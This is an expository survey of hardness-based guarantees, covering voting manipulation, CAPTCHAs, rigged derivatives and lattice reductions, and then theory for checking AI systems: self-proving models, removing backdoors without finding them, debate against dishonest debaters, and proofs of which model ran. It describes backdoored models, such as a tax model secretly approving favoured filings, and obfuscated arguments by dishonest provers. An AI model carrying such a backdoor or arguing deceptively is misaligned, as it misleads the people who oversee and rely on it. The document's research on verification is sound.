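Theorists also looked for a result covering all reasonable voting rules. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections can be manipulated often*, considered three-candidate elections in which every voter's ranking is random. They proved that a random voter who switches to another random ranking benefits with non-negligible probability. The result holds for every rule that treats the candidates alike and is far from a dictatorship. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended it to four or more candidates and concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations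 completely". Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition that the rule treats candidates alike.

These theorems have the same limitation as SWIFFT's proof, because they are informative about growth rates and nearly useless at any actual size. Mossel and Rácz show that the share of random elections in which some voter gains from a false ballot is at least

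ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶),

where n is the number of voters, k is the number of candidates and ε measures how far the rule is from one that nobody can manipulate. For 100 voters, 5 candidates and ε = 0.1, this guarantees a share of only about 1 in 10^304. Mossel and Rácz made no attempt to optimise the bound, and the true share may be vastly larger. The practical case against the barrier therefore depends mostly on the algorithms and experiments.

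### Replies in defence of the barrier

Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that their theorem is only a worst-case result. They replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it proves only that some election rewards a false ballot. Later theorems about random elections have weakened this reply.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, gave three reasons why the barrier might still have some value:

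- Real voters do not rank candidates at random.
- The theorem for four or more candidates covered only rules that treat candidates alike.
- Perhaps only a few voters can find a useful false ballot, while most cannot.

Mossel and Rácz removed the second reason within months. The first reason is correct but may not help the defenders, because real preferences have structure that a cheating voter can exploit. Conitzer and Walsh report that manipulation often becomes easier to compute when voters judge all candidates on a single scale, such as left to right. Faliszewski and Procaccia still considered the question unsettled in 2010, because nobody had a general result for realistic votes.

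*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends worst-case results as a first step, arguing that there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if an efficient algorithm always solves it. This is a good reason for theorists to study worst-case hardness, but it gives an election organiser no protection.

Manipulators' lack of information may protect elections better than their lack of computing power. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to misreport their preferences strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks saw only partial information, such as how many first-place votes each candidate received. They learned to exploit the Borda count but had little success against instant-runoff voting, although a voter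 with full information could benefit from manipulating it.

Hardness does not explain this difference, because six candidates allow only 720 rankings, few enough for a computer to check them all. One of the two most resistant rules was Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. Bartholdi and colleagues had listed it among the rules that a voter who knows all the other ballots can manipulate using their simple procedure.

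Even so, researchers still use the 1989 idea. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) lists computational hardness among the advantages of instant-runoff voting, along with evidence that opportunities to manipulate it are rare in most settings. Schierreich (2024), in *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era*, calls hardness a "complexity shield" and asks whether quantum computers could weaken it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) applies the idea to the leaderboards that rank AI models.

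### CAPTCHAs and hard AI problems

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. A typical early example showed a distorted word for the visitor to type. In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford gave such tests a theory modelled on cryptography.

They define an AI problem as a set of questions with correct answers and a probability distribution over the questions. The problem is hard if no current program answers at least a share δ of random questions correctly within a time limit τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

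- At least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- Anyone who has a program that passes with probability greater than η can use it to solve a hard AI problem.

The second condition is a reduction, and unlike the voting theorem, it deals with random instances from the start. But the AI problem is often almost the same as the test. In one of the paper's constructions, the problem is to label randomly distorted pictures, and visitors must do the same to pass the test. SWIFFT's reduction is more informative because it links a new function to a problem mathematicians had already studied for other reasons.

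Von Ahn and colleagues argued that breaking a CAPTCHA would also have a benefit. They hoped that attacks on CAPTCHAs would advance AI, just as attacks on cryptography had led to better factoring algorithms.

Programs began breaking CAPTCHAs almost immediately. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik reported programs that solved 92% of the tests in EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA that Yahoo used, and 33% in the harder Gimpy. By 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had reached 99.8% accuracy on the hardest distorted-text tests of Google's reCAPTCHA. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer reported solving 100% of the image tests in a later version. People do worse on some tests. In a 2023 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues, participants solved 50% to 84% of distorted-text tests, depending on the conditions.

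CAPTCHAs brought only part of the hoped-for benefit to AI research. Mori and Malik used the tests to develop general methods for recognising objects. But Goodfellow's team had built its system to read house numbers in street photographs and then broke the CAPTCHA with it, so the CAPTCHA did not prompt that advance. Other attackers needed no AI, because they could buy solutions from human workers. Marti Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that services were selling these for about a dollar per thousand. The definition of a CAPTCHA does not cover this attack, because it compares programs with people and assumes the people are honest visitors.

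Cryptographers can respond to faster computers by choosing larger parameters, which add little work for honest users and a great deal for attackers. CAPTCHA designers have no equivalent way to maintain security over the long term, because more distortion also makes the test harder for people, whose eyesight does not improve as programs do. The CAPTCHA hardness assumption was also explicitly about current programs, so it never supported a claim about later ones. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that reCAPTCHA now depends heavily on cookies and browsing history, which are unrelated to hard AI problems.

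### Rigged financial products

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge, studies a case in which hardness helps the wrong party. The case involves derivatives, here contracts whose payments depend on a bundle of assets such as mortgages. The seller knows which assets are bad, or "lemons", and the buyer does not. Economists had argued that derivatives reduce the cost of this imbalance.

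Suppose a seller has 1,000 assets, 20 of them lemons, and creates 100 derivatives that each depend on 100 assets. An asset can appear in several derivatives. For simplicity, assume a lemon always defaults and any other asset defaults half the time. A derivative pays out unless more than 60 of its assets default.

If the seller assigns assets at random, each derivative contains about two lemons and fails to pay about 3% of the time. A dishonest seller can instead pick ten derivatives, put ten of the lemons into each, and fill the other places at random. These derivatives contain about eleven lemons each and fail about 14% of the time.

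The buyer can see which assets each derivative contains, and the ten rigged derivatives share unusually many of the same twenty assets. They form a dense cluster in the network that links derivatives to assets. A buyer can find the cluster in this small example because there are only about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten derivatives from 100. With 100 rigged derivatives among 1,000, the number of choices rises to about 10^140.

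Smarter methods than exhaustive search exist, but Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random network from one with a hidden cluster if the cluster is not too dense. Under this assumption, buyers with limited computing power cannot tell honest derivatives from rigged ones. The lemons can then cost these buyers more than if the seller had never created derivatives.

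This argument has all five parts, including the distribution that the voting theorem lacks. Its assumption is about random networks, so there is no gap between the worst case and the typical case. But the hardness benefits the seller, who knows where the cluster is, because the buyer must solve the hard problem to check the product. Inspectors looking for a hidden backdoor in an AI model can be in the same position as the buyer.

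The theorem shows what a seller could do, but it is not evidence that any seller has done it. Buyers could also avoid the problem by insisting on a public random draw to assign the assets, which would prevent the seller from planting a cluster. SWIFFT's designers used the digits of π for a similar purpose.

### Why lattices are unusual

Arora and colleagues had to assume average-case hardness directly, as most cryptographers do. Ajtai instead derived it from worst-case hardness for lattices, but few problems allow this.

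The discrete logarithm problem has a partial worst-case guarantee. The problem is to find the exponent x, given a number g and the value of g^x modulo a prime. Suppose you want to solve 3^x = 13 modulo 17. You can multiply 13 by a random power of 3, say 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 17, to get 14. If a solver for random instances finds that 14 is 3⁹, then x must be 9 − 5 = 4. A solver for random instances can therefore be used to solve every instance with the same prime.

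This reduction doesn't cover other primes, some of which might be much weaker. Shor's quantum algorithm solves the problem for every prime. Ajtai's reduction is much broader because it covers every lattice of a given dimension.

Security proofs are difficult to base on NP-complete problems, even though the evidence for their worst-case hardness is stronger than for lattice problems. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, which Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan first presented in 2003, shows why for non-adaptive reductions. A non-adaptive reduction fixes all its queries to the average-case solver before receiving any answers. If such a reduction led from an NP-complete problem to the average case of any problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check), the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes of increasingly difficult problems, would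 collapse to its third level. Most theorists believe that no two neighbouring levels of the hierarchy are equal.

The idea goes back to Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, who proved a more restricted version in 1993. Suppose that a reduction of this kind could decide whether a logic puzzle has a solution. A sceptic could then use it to check a claim that a puzzle has none:

1. The sceptic runs the reduction and writes down all the random questions it would ask.
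2. The person making the claim answers them, and supports every "yes" with a solution that the sceptic can check.
3. The sceptic cannot check a "no" directly, but knows roughly what share of random questions should have the answer "yes". If the person gives too many false "no" answers, that share comes out too low.

Given a little extra information for each puzzle size, unsolvable puzzles would therefore have short, checkable proofs that they have no solution. Theorists doubt that such proofs exist for all unsolvable puzzles, and if they did, the collapse would follow. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the argument to reductions that tolerate some mistakes by the average-case solver, which is the type cryptographers need.

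The barrier leaves several possibilities open:

- **Adaptive reductions:** Later questions may depend on earlier answers. SWIFFT's reduction works this way, because each round starts from the shorter vector that the previous round found.
- **Reductions that use the solver's code:** The barrier covers only reductions that treat the solver as a sealed box. In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara found a reduction outside this class for a problem about compressing data, though nobody has shown that problem to be NP-complete.
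- **Direct assumptions:** Random instances of an NP-complete problem may well be hard. The barrier limits only how someone could prove this from worst-case hardness.
- **Problems that are not NP-complete:** The barrier does not apply to them at all.

Lattice cryptography belongs in the last group. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2004 that when the approximation factor is around √n or larger, there are short proofs both that a lattice has a short vector and that it has none. If any NP-complete problem had short proofs of both kinds, every problem in NP would too, which most theorists doubt. The factors in Ajtai's theorem and in SWIFFT's proof are well above √n.

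Lattice problems therefore avoid the barrier, but their hardness lacks the support that NP-completeness would give. An efficient algorithm for the chess federations' voting rule would settle the P versus NP question and solve thousands of other problems. Finding one for SWIFFT's lattice problem would be much less surprising, because it would have no known consequences of that kind.

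## Theorems about AI systems that use reductions

Ajtai's reduction turns any algorithm that works on random instances into one that works on every lattice. Cryptographers use the reduction only to argue that no such algorithm exists, and never run the reduction itself. Some theorems about AI systems have a similar structure, but they describe procedures that people could run to check or repair a model's answers.

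### Models that prove their answers

A model that answers 99% of test questions correctly may still be wrong about the one you need answered. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to accompany each answer with a proof that a simple program can check.

The method builds on interactive proofs, a concept from the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim and answers questions from a fast verifier, which then accepts or rejects. The verifier needs two properties:

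- **Completeness:** An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer.
- **Soundness:** No prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer, except with a small probability s.

Soundness holds for every question and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. The guarantee about the model's own performance is weaker because it holds only on average. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on questions drawn from a stated distribution. Such a model must be correct with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

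The experiment uses greatest common divisors. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the sum, so none can be larger than 6. Wrong answers have no valid proof, so s is zero in this case. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails because adding whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

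Amit and colleagues trained language models with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. A model trained only to answer was correct 99.8% of the time but gave no proofs. A model trained on answers with proofs was correct 98.8% of the time and proved 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accepted proofs raised the share of answers a partly trained model proved to nearly 80%, but took four million iterations. The best method, which added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples, produced a model that proved 96.0% of its answers.

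That model was correct 98.6% of the time. On 1,000 questions, it would give about 960 proved answers, 26 correct answers without a valid proof, and 14 wrong answers. The verifier would reject the 40 answers in the last two groups. The model without proofs makes about 2 mistakes per 1,000 questions, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a hardness assumption, so faster computers and better algorithms cannot weaken it. It does require a verifier for the task, which exists in principle for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. However, the honest prover may need an infeasible amount of computation. Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task.

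Other researchers have tried to relax the requirement that a person write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains verifiers as well as provers. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a method for learning a verifier from examples of correct reasoning. The method keeps every candidate verifier that fits the examples and accepts an argument only if all of them accept it. If a correct verifier is among the candidates, the combined verifier never accepts a faulty argument. However, the theorem uses a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates, which could be enormous. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person, who may make mistakes.

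### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces backdoors with the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious filings. The model is 90% accurate, but its developer has secretly made it approve every filing from certain people. Cryptographic assumptions imply that some checks on models cannot succeed, so Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a buyer can remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without looking for germs.

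The method uses random self-reducibility, which means you can answer any instance of a problem by solving random instances of it. The discrete logarithm problem and addition both have this property. If a program adds and subtracts modulo 17, and you want 9 + 12 without asking for it directly, you can pick a random number, say 5. You then ask for 9 + 5 = 14 and 12 − 5 = 7, and finally for 14 + 7, which is 4 modulo 17. If the modulus is large and the program is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs, all three calls are correct about 61% of the time. The majority answer of 101 such attempts is wrong about 1% of the time.

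The final query always contains two numbers whose sum is 4, so a deliberate attacker could defeat the method by corrupting only those pairs, about 6% of all inputs, rather than scattering errors at random. The method can resist an attacker only if each query, taken on its own, looks like a random input.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for linear functions. Suppose the correct output for two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 10, is 3a + 2b + 1. At (2, 3) the correct output is 13, but a backdoor makes the model return 100. The buyer picks random pairs of points that lie on a straight line with (2, 3), on the same side of it, and extends the model's outputs back along the line:

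| Points queried | Model's outputs | Estimate at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) and (8, 6) | 21 and 37 | 13 |
| (5, 3) and (8, 3) | 22 and 31 | 13 |
| (3, 5) and (4, 7) | 20 and 90 | −50 |

In the first row, the output rises by 16 over two steps of (2, 1), or 8 per step. The output is 21 at (4, 4), which is one step past (2, 3), so the estimate at (2, 3) is 21 − 8 = 13. In the third row, the model gives a wrong output at (4, 7), where the correct one is 27, so that row's estimate is also wrong. The median of the three estimates is still 13.

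The sampling rule makes each point, on its own, uniformly distributed over the whole region. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of pairs contain a point where it is wrong, wherever the attacker put the errors. Randomised smoothing, an older defence, queries points close to the input, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood.

This process amplifies small errors. If the model's outputs in the first row were 21.1 and 36.9, the estimate would be 13.2, so errors of 0.1 would produce an error of 0.2. The amplification is worse with more input variables, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, a typical random point is more than 99% of the way from the centre to the edge. The two queried points therefore tend to lie close together and far from the point of interest. For n input variables, the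 theorem guarantees an answer within δ if the model is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, the model must be accurate to within 1/2000 on most inputs for the theorem to guarantee an answer within 1.

Of the published results, this one most resembles a worst-case to average-case reduction for AI safety. The procedure turns a model that is accurate on most inputs into one that is accurate on every input, including inputs chosen by an attacker. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples.

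The theorems cover only three classes of function:

- **Linear functions** of real-valued inputs, with the inputs spread uniformly over a bounded convex region.
- **Polynomials** under the same conditions. The error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d for degree d, which is about 700 million for cubic polynomials in 100 variables, even before constants.
- **Fourier-heavy functions** of uniformly random inputs that are each +1 or −1. These are weighted sums of products of inputs in which no nonzero weight is very small. They include functions that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees.

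For Fourier-heavy functions, the buyer queries the suspect model to find which products of variables matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, trustworthy data. An attacker cannot change the list of products without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the repaired model contains nothing the attacker chose. But the suspect model must already be very accurate: for yes-or-no functions of 100 variables that need products of at most six variables, the theorem allows errors on fewer than seven inputs in a million.

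The buyer can test the model's average accuracy, but usually has to assume that the correct outputs belong to one of these classes. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the correct outputs follow no pattern, the buyer learns no more from querying the suspect model than from labelled examples, and repairing it is no easier than training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to functions that are common in real data. For trained networks in general, only experiments can show how far good average behaviour extends to rare inputs.

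### Debate as an interactive proof

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a legal contract is well drafted, because the answer depends on human judgement. Computer scientists can model this judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Classical results about interactive proofs require a precise mathematical description of every step of a computation, so they fail when the computation consults an arbitrary oracle.

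In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover, so that two AI systems debate a question and a human judges the result. This works with oracles, but in the original theory both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

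In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step of a computation, debater B points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by repeating the computation. If every step is correct, B has no mistake to point to. The judge therefore needs to make only a small, fixed number of checks, even for a computation with a million human judgements. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate their answers.

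Human judgements vary, so the main theorem treats each one as a probability. In an example from the paper, A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude those with clear flaws. A excludes one and predicts that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If B objects, the judge asks human raters, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

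This version requires that small changes in human judgement do not greatly change the final result. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times that amount. For example, a plan might succeed only if all of 1,000 judgements are favourable. Lowering each probability from 1 to 0.999 then lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0.37, so K is at least 632. The number of human judgements in the protocol grows with K², so debate does not reduce the number needed here.

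Even for K = 1, the constant is large. The judge has to estimate a probability to within about 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples in the protocol as written. As with SWIFFT's proof, the growth rate is more useful than the actual number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this theorem in Lean with different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and that people could in principle verify the whole argument if they had enough time. If people would reach the wrong conclusion after careful study, debate leads to the same wrong conclusion with less human effort. The theorem proves that honesty can win, but not that training will produce honest debaters. A safety case built on debate needs a separate argument for that.

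### Arguments that neither side can check

Debates can save more effort if the debaters break a question into smaller questions and examine only some of them. But a dishonest debater can then split an easy question into parts that are too hard for either side to check. Both may know that the argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. Beth Barnes described this problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020, after it appeared in experiments.

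In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover still splits the question into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Under the older rules, an honest opponent who guesses has a 1% chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the estimator gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. The prover cannot identify an estimate that it knows is too high or too low, so it gains nothing by challenging one. The estimates are also compatible with the whole argument being false, because a 1% chance of error in each of 100 subclaims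 can add up to certainty.

The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues contains a reduction that turns any dishonest prover into an estimator whose probabilities that prover cannot distinguish from the truth. The reduction builds the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so the estimator needs only a moderate amount of extra computation. An honest estimator can therefore beat any dishonest prover on average.

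An honest prover may fail to defend a correct answer, though. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator can assign each a probability of 99%, and the prover gains very little by correcting an error of one percentage point. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. For example, an argument that needs only 80 of 100 tests to pass would survive changes of one percentage point. Without stability, the protocol may reject correct answers, but an honest estimator can still defeat false ones.

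An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim separately. Three researchers who found and fixed the mistake are now co-authors.

### Returning to a single prover

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, and ask when a single prover is enough. A single prover cannot be enough for every computation, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no efficient single-prover system works with every oracle. If one wrong oracle answer among thousands can change the result, the verifier has to check every answer.

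Chen and colleagues give protocols for two cases where this problem does not arise. In the first, the oracle has a simple algebraic form, and in the second, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. To change the result of a robust computation, a dishonest prover must falsify more than that share, which random checks will probably expose. If ε is 1%, 500 random checks fail to catch this less than 1% of the time. The full protocol also has to verify that the prover reported the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies the main tool behind this protocol to evaluating AI models.

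The robustness condition is hard to satisfy. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, all of which must be sound, and eleven people judge each clause. Changing six of the 11,000 answers can still reverse the result. The protocol would then need more than 1,800 checks, while someone could judge each clause once with only 1,000.

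The most efficient protocols are secure only against provers with feasible computing power. They are built partly from hash trees, which let a prover commit to a long list of answers. A hash tree is secure only if nobody can find collisions in its hash function, which could in principle be lattice-based. People would still make the judgements about the contract, and the hardness of the lattice problem would only prevent the prover from changing the list later.

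The other results depend on a different kind of assumption, as the table shows.

| Part | Self-proving models | Repairing a linear model | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined failure | The verifier accepts a wrong answer. | A repaired answer is off by more than δ. | The judge accepts a claim that full human checking would reject. | A dishonest prover wins on average. |
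| Class of attackers | All provers | Anyone who supplies a model that is accurate on average | All dishonest debaters | Provers with about as much computing power as the estimator |
| Distribution of instances | None for soundness | Inputs spread uniformly over a region | None | Questions drawn from a stated distribution |
| Reduction | None; a direct proof for each task | Accuracy on most inputs gives accuracy on all. | One disputed step settles the whole computation. | Any dishonest prover yields an estimator that beats it. |
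| Assumption | The verifier's code fits the task. | The correct outputs are nearly linear. | Small shifts in judgement have small effects. | The honest prover can find a stable argument. |

All four assumptions concern the task or the people judging it, and none is that a problem is hard to solve. New algorithms therefore cannot refute them, but this also means mathematicians cannot test them by looking for attacks. Someone has to check them in each application, and check them again as the task changes if the claim is meant to last for decades.

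### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a different kind of assumption, a conjecture that formalises the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics usually has a reason behind it.

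The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are sequences of simple logic operations that never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. Some circuits have the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 5, 1,024 inputs end in five zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros. You would expect about 32 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is below 1 in 10^14.

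If a circuit has this property anyway, the conjecture says that there is a reason, and that a computer can check it quickly. More precisely, some fast verifier takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Ordinary proofs would be enough if every circuit with the property had a short one. Most theorists doubt this, for the same reason they doubt that every unsolvable logic puzzle has a short proof of unsolvability. The conjecture is weaker because it allows the verifier to wrongly accept some circuits, as long as such circuits are rare among random ones.

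ARC's conjecture reverses the guarantee of self-proving models. Their verifier rejects wrong answers to every question, but the model succeeds only on average. ARC's verifier would accept every circuit that has the property, but it would reject the others only on average. The conjecture alone would therefore not protect anyone from a malicious developer, who could deliberately build a circuit that the verifier wrongly accepts.

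Unlike a hardness assumption, ARC's conjecture implies that a fast algorithm exists, so a long failure to find one would be evidence against it. Of the five parts, it supplies only an assumption. No published reduction connects it to the safety of a trained neural network.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, has said that ARC would abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits turned out to have the property, because the property would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. He considers this very unlikely, because cryptographers expect random reversible circuits to be hard to tell apart from truly random rearrangements of their inputs. A 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture would imply much stronger versions, given a plausible extra assumption.

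ARC has since worked on a related conjecture, described in *Low probability estimation*, that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the system's internal structure can estimate it at least as well. Such a method would be useful for failures too rare to show up in testing. ARC's research so far concerns simple networks with random parameters, and its executive director calls the wider programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

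### Harm that needs no hard computation

Finding a collision in SWIFFT takes an enormous amount of computation, but most of the harm an AI system could do takes far less. The developer of the tax model only has to store a list of favoured people, and looking up a name takes microseconds. Sending money to the wrong account takes no more computation than sending it to the right one.

There is a serious obstacle to copying SWIFFT's guarantee. A reduction would have to turn any harmful output into a solution to a hard problem, but a very simple program can print the same harmful output every time. If the reduction could extract solutions from that fixed output, anyone could run the reduction with that program and solve the problem, so the problem would not be hard. This difficulty does not arise for collisions because they depend on the randomly chosen function, whereas an output that deletes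 a company's records is harmful whatever random numbers the designer drew.

Hardness could still help against attackers who must search for an unusual input to get past a model's safeguards, but not against a developer who built in the harmful behaviour.

Proofs of correct output offer a way around the problem. A program can still print a wrong greatest common divisor, but it cannot get the verifier to accept it. The guarantee therefore covers errors from accidents, poor training and deliberate sabotage, and nobody has to know which one caused the error. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer would not give this guarantee, because the backdoored tax model would pass.

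This reply works only for tasks with a definition of a correct answer that a verifier can apply. Such a definition exists for arithmetic but not for most of what people ask of AI systems. Debate extends the approach to questions of human judgement but requires the stability assumptions. A correct answer can also be harmful. For example, an accurate list of the tax filings least likely to attract an audit would help someone planning fraud.

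The verifier must also check all of the model's outputs before they take effect. If a model can send messages or run programs while it works on its proof, it may do harm before the verifier rejects anything. Rejecting an answer has to be safe too. The best greatest-common-divisor model fails to prove 4% of its answers, which is no problem if the user can compute those another way. A self-driving car that rejected 4% of its steering commands would need a safe way to drive without them.

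## Cryptographic proof of which model ran and on what data

When you send a question to an online AI service, you cannot tell which model wrote the reply. The company may have used a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a cheaper compressed copy. A cryptographic proof can show which model ran, because "this model gave this reply to this prompt" is a claim about a computation. Anyone who gets a verifier to accept a false claim has almost certainly solved a specific hard problem, which in some systems is closely related to the one SWIFFT relies on.

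### Committing to the weights

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In one type, the Ajtai commitment, the provider writes the weights as small integers and hashes them with Ajtai's hash function, which uses a public random table.

A provider who found two sets of weights with the same commitment could later swap one model for the other. But finding such a pair means solving SIS, as the lattice cryptographer Ngoc Khanh Nguyen explains in a set of slides.

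Such pairs exist, as collisions do for SWIFFT, so the guarantee holds only against providers with limited computing power. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which concerns fine-tuning, uses "proof" only for guarantees against provers with unlimited computing power and calls the weaker kind an "argument", so short proofs about large models count as arguments under its definitions.

Most large systems don't use lattices. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that arranges the weights in a hash tree, so its commitment is secure if nobody can find collisions in the hash function BLAKE3. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which also uses hash trees. zkLLM (2024) relies on the discrete logarithm problem for elliptic curves. *ZKTorch* (2025) uses a related commitment called KZG, which needs a stronger assumption and a trusted setup. Shor's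 quantum algorithm would break both elliptic-curve commitments.

Lattice commitments appear in smaller or more theoretical systems:

- Beullens and Seiler designed LaBRADOR, a proof system based on Module-SIS, the version of SIS for module lattices. It proves a computation with about a million constraints in 58 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of what hash-based systems need. In return it needs a stronger assumption, whose quantum security is less certain since the module-lattice results of November 2026.
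- *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) uses lattice commitments because they add up: the commitment to a sum is the sum of the commitments. SWIFFT has the same linearity.
- Chen and colleagues use a Module-SIS commitment in one of the protocols that replace debate with a single prover.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured six systems for proving AI computations, none of which uses lattices.

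### Running the model and proving the result

A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result, which ordinary AI hardware doesn't provide. The hardware rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. If that changes one word of a reply, every later word may change too. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers.

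Sable's proof does its arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, which could let a prover pass off a wrong result that differs from the right one by a multiple of p. Modulo 17, for example, 5 × 4 equals 3, so a prover could claim that the product is 3. Solberg rules this out by proving that the numbers in each equation stay below p. For instance, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers reaches only about a quarter of p.

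Most proof systems for large models check the arithmetic with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the model multiplies the weights 2 and 5 by the inputs 3 and 1 and adds the products to get 11. The line 2 + 3t passes through the weights at t = 0 and t = 1, and the line 3 − 2t passes through the inputs at the same points. The product of the lines, 6 + 5t − 6t², equals 6 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1, which add up to 11.

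A provider who claims 12 must send a different quadratic, one whose two values add up to 12. The verifier then picks a random t, say 10. At t = 10, the commitments fix the values of the two lines at 32 and −17, so the quadratic must equal their product, −544. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false one almost certainly fails this check. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n such rounds.

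Sumcheck needs no hardness assumption, because a theorem limits how often two distinct polynomials can agree. But the commitment needs one, because it must stop the provider from choosing new weights after seeing t.

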